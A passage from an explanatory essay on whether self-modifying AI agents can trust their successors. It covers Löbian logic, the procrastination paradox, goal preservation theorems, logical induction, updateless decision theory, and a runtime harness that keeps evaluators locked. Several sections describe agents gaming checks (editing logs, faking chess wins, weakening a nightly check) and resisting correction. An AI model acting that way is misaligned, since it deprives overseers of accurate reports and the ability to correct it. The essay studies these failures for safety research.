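for every $X$, where $X[\kappa-1]$ is $X$ with $\kappa - 1$ in place of $\kappa$. For example, suppose $T_\kappa$ proves that the agent will keep the no-data rule for $\kappa$ days. The axiom then allows the conclusion that, if $\kappa$ is at least 1, the agent will keep the rule for $\kappa - 1$ days.

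Löb's theorem applies only if the theory proves $\Box X \to X$ without any condition. When $X$ is $0 = 1$, $T_\kappa$ proves only that if $\kappa > 0$, then $T_\kappa$ is consistent. It can't prove that $\kappa > 0$, because its axioms are also true when $\kappa$ is 0.

The new axioms are true for every value of $\kappa$. When $\kappa$ is 0, they require nothing. If all the axioms are true when $\kappa$ is 5, then so is everything $T_\kappa$ proves. This is exactly what the new axioms mean when $\kappa$ is 6, since $\kappa - 1$ is then 5, so they are true there too. The same step works from any number to the next.

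An agent that uses $T_\kappa$ can approve one like itself. Suppose an agent may act only after proving in $T_\kappa$ that no breach will follow for $\kappa$ days, counting today. If it finds no proof, it switches off, which is always safe. Today's agent wants to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule from tomorrow. It reasons as follows:

1. If $\kappa = 0$, there are no days to worry about, and the claim holds.
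2. If $\kappa > 0$, the successor will either switch off or act on a proof that no breach will follow for $\kappa$ days from tomorrow.
3. By the axioms, no breach will then follow for $\kappa - 1$ days from tomorrow.
4. The handover itself causes no breach today, as the agent can check directly. Today and the next $\kappa - 1$ days make $\kappa$ days, which is what it had to prove.

The successor can use the same argument for its own successor. People outside the system know that the axioms are true for every value of $\kappa$, so they can conclude that the agents will keep the rule for any number of days, and therefore forever.

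The agent can't draw that conclusion, because $T_\kappa$ is a weak theory in one respect. Setting $\kappa$ to 0 switches off the new axioms, so ordinary arithmetic already proves every theorem of $T_\kappa$ that doesn't mention $\kappa$. For instance, $T_\kappa$ proves that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0 if $\kappa > 0$, but it can't prove this without the condition. Each act of trust also shortens the guarantee by a day, since a proof about $\kappa$ days supports a conclusion about only $\kappa - 1$. The designer has to express the agent's goal day by day in terms of $\kappa$, and it is hard to say what $\kappa$ means to the agent. The agent behaves as if nothing after day $\kappa$ mattered, but it never learns when day $\kappa$ is.

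### The button that nobody presses

An agent can trust its successors too much as well as too little. Fallenstein and Soares show this with an agent that has a default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that it is worth at least as much as the default. The agent's goal is for somebody to press a certain button at any time. Each day it can press or wait. Pressing is the default and is worth 1. Waiting leaves an identical agent with the same choice the next day, so it is worth whatever that agent achieves.

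Suppose the agent trusts its successor's proofs. It can then prove that waiting is fine:

1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is worth at least 1.
2. If it presses, the goal is met.
3. If it has a proof, the proof is correct, so waiting tomorrow is worth at least 1.
4. Either way, waiting today is worth at least as much as pressing today.

So the agent waits. Every later agent is in the same position and waits too. Each has proved that the button will be pressed, but no agent ever presses it. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

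A theory that trusts all its own proofs is inconsistent, so it can prove false conclusions. But step 3 needs only trust in the successor, which some consistent systems also provide. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* names the waterfall as one such system, and Fallenstein and Soares mention another that uses probabilistic reasoning. The table shows how the argument fares in each logical system.

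| Theory the agents use | Does the argument for waiting work? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set theory throughout | No | The agent can't take step 3, so it presses the button |
| $T_7$, then $T_6$, and so on down | For seven days | The agent that reasons in $T_0$ can't trust a successor and has to press |
| The waterfall | Every day | Each agent can confirm its own condition and trust the next agent |
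| The endless series restricted to "for all" statements | No | "Somebody will press the button" is not a statement of that kind |
| $T_\kappa$ | No | Step 3 needs $\kappa > 0$, which the agent can't prove |

The waterfall's agents go wrong because it includes a false claim about ZF. According to $U_0$, the condition will fail on some day, and that day's agent will press the button because it cannot trust its successor. But if ZF is consistent, the condition never fails.

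The Löbian obstacle stops an agent that uses standard set theory from approving a harmless copy of itself, but it also makes that agent press the button, as the first row shows. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a repair that simply gives agents more trust in their successors may remove this protection.

One commenter in the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* attributes the paradox to a missing base case. Each agent relies on the next to press the button, but no agent is guaranteed to press it. If the universe is finite, or the first agent builds in a countdown, some agent eventually has to press it, and the commenter doubts that the paradox needs solving. This seems right about the button, but a countdown limits how long the chain can rely on this kind of trust, and the endless series were meant to remove such limits.

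A designer can also change the goal so that delay lowers the score. If the value of a press halves each day, the agent can't prove that waiting is as good as pressing now. Fallenstein and Soares show that discounting also makes the comparison between two plans fit the restricted endless series, provided a computer can calculate the values. The comparison becomes a "for all" statement that, at every date, the first plan's score so far plus the most it could still add is at least the other plan's score by any date. But this goal gives very little weight to the distant future, so a long enough period of good behaviour followed by a disaster would score almost as well as good behaviour forever.

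### Forbidding actions instead of trusting proofs

The simplest repair is to put the restrictions in the successor's code, so that the parent doesn't have to trust the successor's reasoning. Suppose the invoice agent writes a successor whose code blocks every outbound transfer that lacks a permission number, and also blocks the installation of any program without the same two blocks. The parent can confirm this by reading the code. Even if the successor reasons badly, the code still stops the transfer. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the parent never has to infer that something is true from the fact that the successor has proved it.

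The successor's code must be able to recognise a forbidden action before it happens. It can do this if the rule forbids actions that lack a permission number, but not if the rule forbids every action that would eventually cause harm. The designer could instead forbid any action the successor hasn't proved safe in $T$, but then the parent has to trust $T$ and the obstacle returns. The ban would also require every later version to keep using $T$, even after one of them had found a better theory.

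If an agent's code bans self-modification, the agent can also get around the ban by writing a separate program to do the editing. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want an agent to treat its own code as just another part of the world.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a version of this approach proposed by someone named Wei. A program receives offers of chocolate and offers of successors, and its designer wants every program in the chain to accept the chocolate. Under Wei's rule, program $X$ accepts successor $Y$ only if Peano arithmetic proves that $Y$ always accepts the chocolate and that $Y$ accepts no successor that $X$ would refuse. Any successor that $Y$ accepts is therefore one that $X$ would have accepted, so it also accepts the chocolate, and the same holds for every later program. $X$ can also accept an exact copy of itself, since the copy accepts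 the same successors.

The drawback is that the programs can never get better at judging successors. Suppose a later program learns stronger mathematics and can prove that a new program always accepts chocolate, something Peano arithmetic can't prove. It still has to refuse the new program because the first program would have refused it.

### Payor's chocolate program

In May 2025, James Payor worked through a repair of the chocolate problem that has no such subset rule. Payor calls a program good if every program in every chain of successors that starts with it accepts the chocolate, so a good program accepts the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The natural design is a program $A$ that accepts the chocolate and accepts $Y$ exactly when $T$ proves that $Y$ is good.

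Anyone who trusts $T$ can see that $A$ is good. But $A$ won't accept a copy of itself unless $T$ proves that $A$ is good, which means proving that

$$\text{for every } Y,\quad \Box\,\text{good}(Y) \to \text{good}(Y).$$

Let $Y$ be a program that refuses the chocolate. $T$ can prove that this $Y$ is not good, so for this $Y$ the line is equivalent to $\Box(0=1) \to 0=1$. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this implication only if it also proves $0 = 1$. So if $T$ is consistent, $A$ rejects its own copy.

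Payor's change is to the definition of a good program. Under the new one, $\text{good}^*(X)$ means that $X$ accepts the chocolate and that

$$\text{for every } Y \text{ that } X \text{ accepts},\quad \Box\,\text{good}^*(Y).$$

A good\* program must have successors that are *provably* good\*, where the old definition only required them to be good. The definition refers to itself, but only inside the box, so the method that produced the sentence $L$ in the proof of Löb's theorem works here too. Let $B$ be a program that accepts the chocolate and accepts $Y$ exactly when $T$ proves $\text{good}^*(Y)$. To accept its own copy, $B$ needs $T$ to prove that

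$$\text{for every } Y,\quad \Box\,\text{good}^*(Y) \to \Box\,\text{good}^*(Y),$$

which is trivially true. $B$ also accepts every successor that $A$ would have accepted, and $A$ itself. Löb's theorem even helps here, because it makes all ways of writing the self-referring definition provably equivalent. Two programs built on different versions will therefore accept each other.

$B$ has proved that each later successor will come with a proof, but not that those successors will accept the chocolate. Somebody still has to trust $T$ to conclude that from the proofs. At the invoice company, that would be a person, which may be a sensible division of labour.

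The word "and" in the new definition matters because an earlier repair that used "or" failed. It counted an action as acceptable if it was safe *or* if $T$ proved it acceptable. For any action, $T$ can then prove "if $T$ proves this acceptable, it is acceptable", so by Löb's theorem $T$ proves every action acceptable. For the same reason, Payor's method suits a rule that every version has to keep, but not a task that some version has to finish, such as pressing the button. A good\* agent would then be one that presses the button or hands over to an agent that $T$ proves good\*. An agent that always hands over to its own copy would qualify, although no copy would ever press the button.

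Payor attributes the difference between the two programs to what each must prove in advance. $A$ needs one proof, of some fixed length, that all later proofs of any length are trustworthy, while $B$ needs only to establish that a proof will exist whenever it accepts a successor. Payor has no precise theory of why this helps, and notes that the basic idea had appeared 13 years earlier.

The repair is also brittle. Consider a program that accepts $Y$ when $T$ proves that $T$ proves $\text{good}^*(Y)$. If $T$ is sound, this program is as safe as $B$, but $B$ can't accept it, because doing so would again require trusting proofs in general. Payor suspects that other simple programs would defeat the method by accidentally referring to themselves in the wrong way. Payor would like a theory that tracks proof lengths and produces the change to the definition, so that nobody has to find it by hand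 for each problem.

### What the repairs leave out

A real successor will also learn things its parent never knew, which is hard to add to the logical models. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's simplest treatment, the parent checks that the successor would act safely for every combination of sensor readings. With 30 yes-or-no sensors, that is more than a billion combinations. The parent could instead prove in general that accurate readings won't spoil the successor's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do this with set theory, but each parent needs a stronger version of it than its successor has, so the theories again get weaker with each generation. They thought parametric polymorphism could probably fix this but had not written out a proof.

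Approval may also be weak evidence that an action is good, because the agents only compare the action with a default. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff imagine an agent that is built to save humanity from an asteroid and does nothing by default. If the first plan it can justify is to save a thousand people and then shut down, it will carry out that plan and let billions die.

Fallenstein and Soares give another reason to study logic-based agents, although they are unrealistic, because logic is a natural tool for reasoning about a successor's source code, even if it is a poor one for reasoning about the physical world. Their 2015 paper *Vingean Reflection* still treated reliable reasoning by an agent about its future versions, which may be far more intelligent, as an open problem.

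Together, the repairs show that a parent can get around the Löbian obstacle and approve a successor that uses the same theory, or an equally strong one, without contradiction. They were offered as mathematical results about simplified agents, not as designs for real ones.

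## Whether an agent that weighs probabilities can trust its later self

An agent that acts only on proof has to prove that its successor is reliable. Under most theories of rational choice, an agent instead assigns probabilities to possible outcomes and takes the action with the highest expected utility, so a successor that is very probably reliable may be good enough. But such an agent might still gain by changing the standard its successor uses, and even if it wouldn't, it needs a reason to rely on the successor's judgement.

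### Which agents would change their own standard

Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent agent will protect its goals from modification, because it is more likely to reach a goal if its later versions pursue it too. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent values the future. At each step of their model, the agent chooses an action and the utility function it will use from the next step on. In another version of the model, instead of a utility function, it chooses its next policy, the rule it uses to pick actions. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies it by a discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, for every step of delay.

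| Agent | Value of an action | Standard it applies | Who it expects to act next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $\mathbb{E}[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}]$ | Its future utility function | Itself, unchanged |
| Ignorant | $\mathbb{E}[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi}]$ | Its present utility function | Itself, unchanged |
| Realistic | $\mathbb{E}[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}]$ | Its present utility function | The modified agent |

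Here $u_t$ is the agent's current utility function and $u_{t+1}$ is the one it will have after the action. $V$ is the value of everything that follows, $\pi$ is the current policy, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy after the modification.

Suppose an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent will use the command, because its new utility function will give every future the highest possible score, $1/(1-\gamma)$. After that it has no reason to play well. In the worst case it cares only about surviving, so that nobody can restore the old function.

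The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep choosing actions as it does now, even if it changes its own code. It therefore sees no difference between modifying itself and leaving itself alone, and may damage itself by accident. The invoice agent made a similar mistake when it bundled five tool calls without considering the log, but it damaged its check rather than itself.

The realistic agent doesn't use the command because it can foresee that its successor would play badly, which is a loss by its present standard. Everitt and colleagues prove by induction that if the first policy is optimal in this sense, every later policy will also act optimally by the first utility function. The agent may still modify itself when the change makes things no worse by that standard. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier version of the result, for agents that modify themselves only when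 they strictly gain from it.

This theorem protects the utility function but not the information that goes into it. Everitt and colleagues point out that the chess agent might keep its goal but alter the chessboard program so that it reports wins. An invoice agent rewarded for a clean nightly report could also keep its goal and edit the log every night.

The realistic agent also protects a bad utility function, so it will resist if its designers try to correct a mistake in the function. For the same reason, an agent that is supposed to learn its utility function gradually may prefer to rewrite itself to stop learning.

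### Agents that choose almost perfectly

Everitt and colleagues assume an agent that always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop that assumption. Their agent may choose an action worth up to $\epsilon$ less than the best one. They ask how much value such an agent could lose from step $t$ onwards because of its earlier self-modifications, and find that the worst case is, up to a constant factor,

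$$\min\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The loss can grow because the agent discounts future rewards. If a modification does no harm until much later, that harm counts for little today, so even a large future loss can fit within today's small margin of error. For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.99, the agent can earn at most 100 from any step onwards. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, the worst possible loss is 0.01 at the start, about 1.5 at step 500, and the full 100 by about step 918.

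Errors in what the agent knows, by contrast, can cause a loss that doesn't grow with time. If its utility function is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ at each step, the agent can lose up to $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 2 points out of 100 with the same numbers. It still chooses perfectly according to that slightly wrong function, so it has no reason to make the function worse. Wrong beliefs about the environment can cause a large loss from the beginning, up to about 99.5 points out of 100 by the formula for that case.

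These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this way. They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody corrects it. Still, the result removes most of the reassurance a designer might take from the realistic agent, because being nearly rational doesn't guarantee that an agent will nearly preserve its goals.

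### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

An agent that wants to leave its successor's standard alone still needs grounds for trusting the successor's conclusions. The Löbian obstacle blocks such trust for agents that reason by proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

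Löb's theorem states that a theory can prove "if I prove $P$, then $P$" only when it can already prove $P$. An agent that weighs probabilities would replace "I prove $P$" with "I give $P$ a probability of at least 90%". If $P$ is $3 \times 5 = 12$, the agent can prove that $P$ is false, so it knows that it gives the opposite statement a probability close to 1. If it also knows that its probabilities for a statement and its opposite add up to 1, it can prove that it gives $P$ a probability close to 0, and therefore below 90%.

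An "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. The agent can therefore prove "if I give $P$ at least 90%, then $P$" without being able to prove $P$, so the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem is false. An ordinary theory can't make the same argument, because it would first have to prove its own consistency.

For an agent that weighs probabilities, the ten-line proof of Löb's theorem breaks at the step from "$L$ has a proof" to "it is provable that $L$ has a proof", because the probabilistic version of this step needs a small margin. If the agent gives a sentence at least 90.1%, it can be almost certain that it gives it at least 90%, but it can't be almost certain of the exact figure. Let $L$ be the sentence "if I give this sentence at least 90%, then $P$". The proof shows only "if I give $L$ at least 90.1%, then $P$". This is slightly weaker than $L$, so the agent hasn't proved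 $L$ and the remaining lines don't follow. The margin can be arbitrarily small, but without one the original proof would go through.

Armstrong's observation removes an objection but doesn't give a reason for trust. As Demski and colleagues note, he did not prove that probabilistic agents will leave their successors alone. His argument also assumes that an agent can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradicting itself.

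### A probability function that describes itself

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in a 2013 draft that such probabilities exist. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence meaning "this sentence is false", which can be neither true nor false. The work on probabilities began at a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, because a language can contain its own probability function even though it can't contain its own truth predicate.

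That function obeys a reflection principle. For every sentence $\varphi$ and all fractions $a$ and $b$,

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P\big(a < P(\text{“}\varphi\text{”}) < b\big) = 1.$$

The $P$ outside the large brackets is the probability the agent actually assigns, and the $P$ inside is the symbol it uses for its own probabilities. If the agent gives $\varphi$ a probability between 0.69 and 0.71, it is certain that the probability is in that range. It can narrow the range as much as it likes, but it can't always state the exact value.

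This margin keeps the liar sentence harmless. Let $G$ mean "I give $G$ a probability below 0.3".

- If the agent gave $G$ less than 0.3, it would be certain that it did, so it would be certain of $G$ and give it a probability of 1.
- If it gave $G$ more than 0.3, it would be certain of that, so it would give $G$ a probability of 0.
- The only value left is 0.3 exactly. The agent is then certain that its probability is extremely close to 0.3, and unsure on which side it falls.

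This principle is hard to build on. The proof shows that a suitable function exists but gives no practical way to calculate it, and Demski and colleagues describe the system as computationally infeasible. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that any such function assigns all its probability to nonstandard models, the same kind of number system that the waterfall of theories requires.

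The agent also can't believe that the whole principle holds for itself. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that a coherent function that obeys the principle must assign probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and obeys the principle. Such an agent can have accurate beliefs about each of its probabilities individually, but it has to rule out the general fact that would justify trusting an exact copy. Other functions can assign probability 1 to their own coherence and to the principle, but they don't obey the principle.

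### Trusting one's own later beliefs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm, computable in principle, that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them every day as a slow process produces proofs. For example, if there is no efficient way to predict the digits of $\pi$, the algorithm learns to give about 10% to "the $n$th digit of $\pi$ is a 7" for large $n$.

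"Logical Induction" treats each probability as a price in a market. On day $n$, a share in the statement $\varphi$ costs $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ dollars, and it is worth one dollar if $\varphi$ is true and nothing otherwise. A logical inductor is any series of prices that no trader can exploit using a strategy that a computer can calculate in reasonable time. Exploiting the market means making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices never reflected some simple pattern, a trader could exploit them by repeatedly betting on it, so the prices must eventually reflect the pattern.

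If a logical inductor's axioms are consistent, it learns to expect no contradiction from them within any stated, computable length of time. This is weaker than believing they will never produce one, but it may be all that an agent with a limited life needs.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, sets out what a logical inductor believes about its later self. Let $f(n)$ be some later day. The inductor's present probability is approximately the average of what it expects to believe then:

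$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) \approx_n \mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\big].$$

The small $n$ beside the sign means that the difference goes to zero as $n$ grows. Meeting this condition isn't enough for trust. Suppose the agent gives $\varphi$ a probability of 50% today and is sure that tomorrow it will work out the answer and then believe the opposite. Its expected probability for $\varphi$ tomorrow is still 50%, so the condition holds even though tomorrow's agent is always wrong.

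A better definition of trust would be that if the agent learned that its later self gives $\varphi$ more than 90%, it would now give $\varphi$ at least about 90% too, but another liar sentence shows that this is too strong. Let $\chi$ mean "my later self gives $\chi$ less than 90%". If the agent learns that its later self gives $\chi$ more than 90%, it knows that $\chi$ is false, so it is right to disagree. It can do this because it has more precise information about the later self's probability than the later self can use.

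The self-trust theorem therefore blurs the threshold:

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\big(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p_n\big)\big]\ \gtrsim_n\ p_n\cdot\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\big(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p_n\big)\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The other indicator, $\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}$, shows whether the later probability exceeds $p_n$, but it rises gradually from 0 to 1 over a short interval of length $\delta_n$ instead of jumping. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that its later self will be more than 90% sure of some statement. Ignoring the gradual rise, the agent must then assign a probability of at least about 36% to the statement being true and its later self being that sure of it.

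This is the best result so far on whether an agent can rely on its own later verdicts, and it applies even when the agent doesn't know what those verdicts will be. But it holds only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. The algorithm is also very inefficient and doesn't make decisions. Garrabrant and colleagues call it theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

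A more basic difficulty for a self-modifying system is that the later self in the theorem is the same algorithm after more time to think. If the invoice agent retrains its weights or rewrites its checker, its successor is a different program, and the theorem gives no reason to trust it.

### Trust as not wanting to interfere

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of decisions instead of beliefs. They treat an agent as a series of moments, with one decision at each. An earlier moment trusts a later one if, given the opportunity to make any of a particular set of modifications to the later moment, it doesn't prefer to make one. The agent's properties tile if its earlier moments trust its later ones.

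Many ordinary agents fail this test. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for \$10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you \$100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses you \$10, so under most decision theories you should refuse. Before the flip, however, being someone who pays is worth \$45 on average, so an ordinary agent would then want to rewrite itself so that it pays.

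Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids the conflict. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. It pays the \$10, so it has nothing to gain from rewriting itself first.

One version of the theory, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once. It considers every possible table of responses to observations and picks the one with the highest expected utility. To prove that this agent tiles, Demski and colleagues assume policy fairness, which means that the utility of a policy depends only on how the agent ends up behaving. Any self-modifying policy $\pi_m$ has a counterpart, $\mathrm{eff}(\pi_m)$, that behaves the same way from the outside but never modifies itself. Where the original solders its own circuits, the counterpart pretends to, and then acts as the altered robot would have acted. By policy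 fairness,

$$\mathbb{E}(u \mid \pi_m) = \mathbb{E}(u \mid \mathrm{eff}(\pi_m)).$$

So no self-modifying policy can be better than every policy without self-modification, which completes the proof.

Some fairness assumption is necessary, since a world could reward agents for rewriting themselves. But policy fairness excludes a common reason for self-modification, because it implies that saving time doesn't matter. A rewrite that makes the same decisions in half the time would therefore have no value.

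The proof is also too easy, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge. The Vingean principle requires an agent to trust a successor whose decisions it can't predict, but this agent works out every decision in a single calculation, so it never has to trust decisions made at another time.

### Trust between separate decisions

An older version of the theory, UDT 1.0, is closer to what the Vingean principle requires. It chooses only the response to the observation at hand and remains uncertain about its other choices:

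$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big).$$

An agent that weighs probabilities can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice. Before the second press, someone erases its memory of the first but tells it that this is the second. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, red is worth \$4 on average and green only \$2. It may therefore press red both times, and would gain from rewriting itself to press green.

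Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases by adding an assumption called policy coordination. If a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must also rate each action in that policy at least as highly as the action it would actually take. With this assumption and policy fairness, they prove that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. But they call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which is what the theorem was supposed to explain.

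Their main theorem replaces it with more detailed assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** Each self-modification fixes a single response to one other observation, and that response can't be a further self-modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Making the modification is worth exactly as much as only pretending to, while giving the fixed response anyway.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it always follows the rule of UDT 1.0, although it may not know which actions the rule will select.
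- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the best later action, judged on its own, also belongs to the best pair of actions across the two situations.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** The agent expects at least as much value from "whatever turns out to be the best later action" as it would from naming the best pair of actions outright.

In simplified form, this last assumption is

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}\big(u \mid a \text{ now, the best action later}\big)\ \ge\ \max_{a,\,a'} \mathbb{E}\big(u \mid a \text{ now, } a' \text{ later}\big).$$

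To illustrate the proof, suppose the invoice agent could decide tonight that if an unusual invoice arrives tomorrow, its successor will hold it for a person to read.

1. By fine-grained fairness, fixing this response is worth the same as leaving the successor alone and having it hold the invoice anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best pair of actions, one tonight and one tomorrow.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least as much if it knows only that its successor will take the second action of the best pair, whatever that is.
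4. By action coordination, this is the action the successor would choose for itself.
5. The agent already knows that its successor chooses in this way. Leaving the successor alone is therefore worth at least as much as fixing its response.

In this proof, unlike the one for whole policies, the agent trusts a decision it hasn't predicted, based on a general fact about how its successor decides. Demski and colleagues therefore consider it a Vingean result.

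But the agent's trust still comes largely from Faith in Joint Argmax. Suppose the agent calculates that holding the invoice is worth 10 points and thinks there is a 20% chance that its successor will make a mistake worth 0 points. It then values the successor's choice at 8 points, so it would rather commit to a response tonight. Faith in Joint Argmax rules out this doubt. But it allows the agent to overestimate how well its successor will choose, so an overconfident agent could satisfy every assumption.

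Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and say it almost violates the Vingean principle. In an alternative theorem, the agent needs faith in only one choice at a time, given what it does elsewhere. This theorem requires a stronger assumption about coordination, namely that learning what the agent does in one situation never changes the best action in another.

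They present all these results as preliminary sketches and call the restrictions on self-modification severe. They expect researchers can relax these restrictions but not remove them. An agent that learns from experience can't find out whether a permanent change was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

In the proof, the agent also calculates expected values inside other expected values, which raises the problems of self-reference again. Demski and colleagues propose logical induction as a starting point for dealing with this, but it doesn't combine easily with updateless decisions. An updateless agent relies on its initial beliefs, and a logical inductor's beliefs can be almost anything before it has done much computation. Such an agent would also have to weigh all the states of belief it might reach, and a description of one is far longer than any sentence to which the inductor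 assigns a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extending logical induction to these longer sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with some further conditions, this extension would allow a more realistic theorem, though they expect even that to be "woefully unrealistic".

### Why a stable agent can still have a bad check

Even if all of this worked and the company could prove that its invoice agent would never want to change its successors, it would know something about the agent's preferences but not whether the nightly check is accurate. A realistic agent avoids modifications that would reduce utility as measured by its present utility function. If that function counts invoices and gives no weight to the log, bundling the tool calls doesn't reduce utility, so the agent is free to do it.

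The theorems also apply to any utility function, good or bad. An agent that cares only about speed and sends invoices wherever they get processed fastest would preserve that goal as faithfully as a careful agent preserves its respect for the rule. Both could truthfully report that their standards hadn't changed, so the report wouldn't help the company tell them apart.

Stability is valuable when the company already has good evidence about an earlier version. In the earlier illustration, a pass from an intact check lowered the risk of misalignment to 0.6%. If each later update had a 1% chance of making an aligned agent misaligned, the risk would rise to about 26% after 30 updates. If the agent reliably preserved its standards, the risk would stay at 0.6%, and the company could rely on the original check for much longer. The theorems can't provide the evidence about the earlier version, so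 the company has to get it elsewhere.

If an agent is misaligned from the start, goal stability makes the check worse. An agent that wants its later versions to keep their goals has a reason to avoid correction. A working check would show people that it needs correcting, so the agent would do better to weaken the check.

Demski and colleagues suggest that their definition could also apply to this problem, with the agent trusting people instead of its successor. An agent that trusted people this way would not want to change their decisions about it, including decisions to modify it or shut it down. That would remove its motive for interfering with the check. But they don't prove a theorem for this case, and they write that tiling theorems are still a long way from providing much practical guidance.

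Motive also explains little of what has gone wrong so far. Agent 114, for instance, may have been careless. The Darwin Gödel Machine is probably closer to the ignorant agent, which changes itself without considering the effect, than to the updateless agent. A proof that an agent doesn't want to corrupt its successor would not rule out its doing so by accident.

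## Keeping part of the check outside the system's reach

The invoice company can let its agent rewrite most of itself and still keep part of the check where the agent's updates can't change it. If the evaluator and test cases are kept there, the agent can't add destinations for the evaluator to skip or drop the test cases it fails. The company can also lock the acceptance gate, so that the agent can't approve its own updates, and the record of approvals, so that staff can see what they approved and return to it. A part is fixed if the agent can't change it, even though people still can and sometimes will need to.

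Locking one part doesn't protect the others. A locked checker would still have passed the bundled tool, so the company also needs evidence the agent can't alter, such as the firewall's record.

### The Self-Healing Harness

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, tried this arrangement on language-model agents that write rules for themselves. The model's weights stay the same. The agent can write rules in plain language, store them in a workspace and follow them in later tasks. It can't edit the evaluator, the acceptance gate, the stored test sessions or the record of accepted rules. A rule goes through four stages:

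1. **Detect.** After each turn, an evaluator scores the agent's work. It looks for scores that have stopped improving at a low level or have dropped well below their best. A more detailed evaluation must confirm the problem before it counts as evidence.
2. **Notice.** The harness writes the finding to the workspace.
3. **Heal.** The agent reads the finding and writes a candidate rule.
4. **Validate.** The gate tests the candidate and decides whether to keep it.

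To test a rule, the gate replays up to three sessions with a similar failure and up to two "protected" sessions in which something had gone well. Let $\Delta_j(s)$ be the change in measure $j$ on session $s$ when the rule is in force, and let $\hat\jmath$ be the measure the rule is meant to improve. The gate keeps the rule if

$$\Delta_{\hat\jmath}(s) \ge 0.05 \ \text{ for some failed session } s, \qquad \Delta_j(s) > -0.05 \ \text{ for all replayed } s \text{ and all } j.$$

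A single clear loss is therefore enough to reject a rule, however large its gains are.

Tayebati and colleagues ran four models on four sets of tasks, with and without the harness. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate rejected 1,062 of them. It based 383 of the rejections on replays, and in 211 of these the rule had fixed the failure it was written for but made a protected session worse. A gate that tested only the original failure would have accepted all 211. Some of these declines may be noise, because the agents behave differently from run to run and the gate replayed each session only once. But two protected sessions can't reveal much of the damage a rule might do, so the gate probably missed other harmful rules.

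Agents with the harness scored higher on task completion in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance would explain. The comparisons also don't show that the gate helped, because the harness gives the agent extra feedback. The researchers did not run agents that kept every rule they wrote, which would have been necessary to separate the two effects.

The gate was much weaker when it couldn't replay sessions. In those cases, it tried the rule on the next three sessions and kept it if the failure became less frequent. With no earlier record, it counted the failure as having happened every time, so the rule was kept if just one of the three sessions avoided the failure. It also had no protected sessions to test. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay was impossible, the gate rejected no rules.

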